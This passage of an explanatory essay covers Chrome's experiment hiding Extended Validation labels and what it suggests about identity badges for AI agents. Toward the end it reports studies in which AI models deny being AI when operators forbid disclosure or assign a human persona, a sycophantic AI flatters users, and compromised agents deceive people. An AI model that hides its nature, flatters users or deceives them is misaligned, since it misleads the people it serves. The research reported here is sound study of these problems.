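Name collisions matter only if people read the names. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this in *The Web’s Identity Crisis* (2019) on Chrome users who didn't know they were in an experiment. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV label from a random 1% of users of its standard version, and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of installations in each group. Users without the label still saw the padlock, so a real bank's site looked the same to them as a perfect copy whose owner couldn't get an EV certificate.

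If people relied on the label, its absence should have made some of them leave or keep their card details to themselves. The two groups behaved almost identically:

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Label shown | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page load | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, per offer from Chrome to fill them in | 55.52% | 55.91% |
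| Downloads started, per page load | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Security panel opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The experiment had enough users to detect quite small effects. The 95% confidence interval for form submissions runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so hiding the label probably prevented no more than about three submissions per 1,000 page loads.

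Users who saw the label opened the panel behind it about 12 times as often, but did little once it was open. They may have opened it out of curiosity, or by accident because the label was large.

Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, using three measures for each. One of the 60 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On that site, users without the label loaded 14.3 pages on average, and users with it loaded 18.6. The difference might be a real effect, but the researchers couldn't adjust for how much each group browsed overall.

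Everyone in the experiment was on a genuine site, often a familiar one, so the customers who carried on were right to do so. This weakness is hard to avoid. Some customers might have paid more attention to a missing label if the web address had also looked odd. A few careful users could also have reacted without noticeably changing the averages. All six researchers worked for Google, which makes Chrome, although earlier laboratory studies by others had similar results. In one, with 27 participants, the label didn't help people detect two kinds of phishing attack even after they had learned what it meant.

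To test whether people would notice a collision like Carroll's, the team showed 1,242 people in the US and the UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The label gave the right country, no country, or a wrong one (Mexico, Russia or Brazil). The country did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned an odd country code. One of them had never seen "MX" on a PayPal page but thought that it "seems legit".

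Web addresses worked little better. When 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, 85% identified the site as Google and 13% gave the real domain. Six other ways of displaying the address, all meant to draw attention to the domain, didn't significantly change how willing people were to log in. The participants knew they were being asked about a website, so they were probably more attentive than people visiting a site to pay a bill.

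### The end of the label

Safari dropped the company name in 2018. In August 2019, O'Brien announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome 77 would move the name into the panel behind the padlock. Mozilla planned to follow with Firefox in October, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. A Mozilla developer argued that there was little evidence that users understood the label or that it made them safer.

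The Chrome team also said, in an explanation published by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, that the label took up space and could display confusing company names. The team acknowledged, fairly, that no single study proves the label useless or impossible to improve. Thompson and colleagues cite a redesigned label that people found easier to understand, but nobody had tested whether it helped them spot the attacks in question.

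People did notice the padlock, but they read too much into it. It showed only that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a valid certificate. Phishing sites can get an ordinary certificate as easily as anyone else, and by 2019 they commonly did. In June of that year, the FBI warned people not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon or "https" in its address. Yet among people who explained their answers in the PayPal and HSBC survey, 16% to 35%, depending on the group, gave the padlock or "https" as a reason for feeling comfortable.

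### How far the lessons apply to agents

A scammer impersonating the airline could register a company with the same name in another state or country and get that company's agent certified. The agent's DID or registration number would differ from the airline's, but the label on the woman's phone would probably show only the name. If people interpret the country as the survey participants did, adding it to the label would help very few of them.

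**Missing labels.** An impostor may not need a badge. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people rated AI products without a trustworthiness label about the same as products with a middling one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images helped people reject false claims that came with a labelled image, but made them more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled images made by humans. If honest airlines' agents carried badges, a passenger might similarly assume that a message without a badge was an ordinary message from a person.

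**People may read "verified" as "safe".** The researcher James Burton obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", so browsers displayed those words beside his site's address. A "verified" badge on an agent could mislead people in the same way, even if the agent's name is ordinary, because it doesn't show what was checked. People may also keep trusting a badge after the checks behind it have lapsed. *Verified, not generated* (2026) found that university students relied on an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study materials instead of checking the materials themselves. The paper warns that the label could keep reassuring them even if the experts' checks became cursory or a model update changed the material. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

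The evidence from browsers is less discouraging when the software, rather than the user, checks the certificate. If the certificate has expired or belongs to another domain, the browser interrupts the user with a full-page warning. Thompson and colleagues report that redesigned warnings of this kind persuaded more people to turn back, and they recommend using them when a domain looks suspiciously like a popular one.

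The woman's assistant could do more than a browser, because it may know which airline she means. It could take the airline's domain from her booking confirmation, compare it with the domain in the agent's record and refuse to send her passport number if they differ. This check would work even if another company had the same name as the airline. But a scammer could avoid it by texting her directly. Warnings about missing records would also be premature, because so few honest agents have signed records. She would see a warning for nearly every agent and soon learn to ignore it.

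An assistant also won't necessarily check a record just because it can. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave coding assistants research software to install, sometimes with trust signals they could have verified. The assistants took at least one step to verify the software in 8 of 1,344 trials with such a signal (0.6%) and in none of the 384 without one. Seven of the eight involved the same software project. Browsers check certificates reliably because their developers wrote the check into the program. An assistant's developers would have to do the same, as the Berlin team plans to do for its agents.

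### What agents tell people today

In Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven annotators went through the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They recorded whether each agent tells people that it is an AI and how it identifies itself to websites:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
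|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Supports watermarks in the images or other media it generates | 3 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and its IP addresses | 7 |
| Uses a user-agent string like Chrome's and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The paper summarises the first row as showing that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI. The evidence is weaker than this claim, because the team read documents and didn't test the agents. Some of the 21 may disclose it without saying so in their documentation. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

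Providers of business software generally leave disclosure to the customer that deploys the agent. If the airline's contractor built its agent with such software, the contractor would have to decide what passengers see.

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* still describes the situation on 31 December 2025, so its figures predate the EU's disclosure duty and leave out newer agents such as Muse. The share of agents that disclose may well have risen since.

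A person who sees no label can ask whether they are talking to an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond when a user asks this directly, with 7,000 test cases in text and 42,000 in voice. Models often disclosed that they were AI under an ordinary instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." They did so much less often when told to play a human character. Some almost never did when the operator had forbidden it, so asking is least reliable when the operator wants to deceive the user.

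Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully regardless of the operator's instructions. They argue against relying on labels in the interface because whoever deploys the model can leave them out, and because people stop noticing them. Phone calls also have no screen to display a label.

### Studies of labels on AI systems

There is very little research on identity badges for agents. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and 78% said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. Sumsub, which sells identity verification, commissioned the survey. The answers show that people like the idea, but people might also have said they liked seeing a company's verified name in their browser, and Chrome's users behaved no differently when it disappeared. More trust isn't necessarily a benefit either,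 because a badge would also increase people's trust in a scammer who managed to get one.

Experiments on simpler labels give little reason to expect "You are chatting with an AI" to have much effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to see no label or one of three labels on an AI system that flattered its users. The plain label, which stated only that the system was an AI, did not significantly change any measure of how people saw it. Labels that warned of the flattery reduced trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. The plain label might matter more when people think they are talking to a human, as the woman might when she reads a text from her airline.

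*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using agents that an attacker had compromised, found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because users took them as a sign of openness. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make it easy to check the facts. Experience seemed to help, since more than 90% of the people an agent had deceived said they became more cautious.

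None of these experiments showed people a badge naming an agent's verified operator and then sent them an impostor. A useful test would include one impostor with no badge and another with a genuine badge issued to a different company with the same name, and would count how many people gave out their passport numbers.
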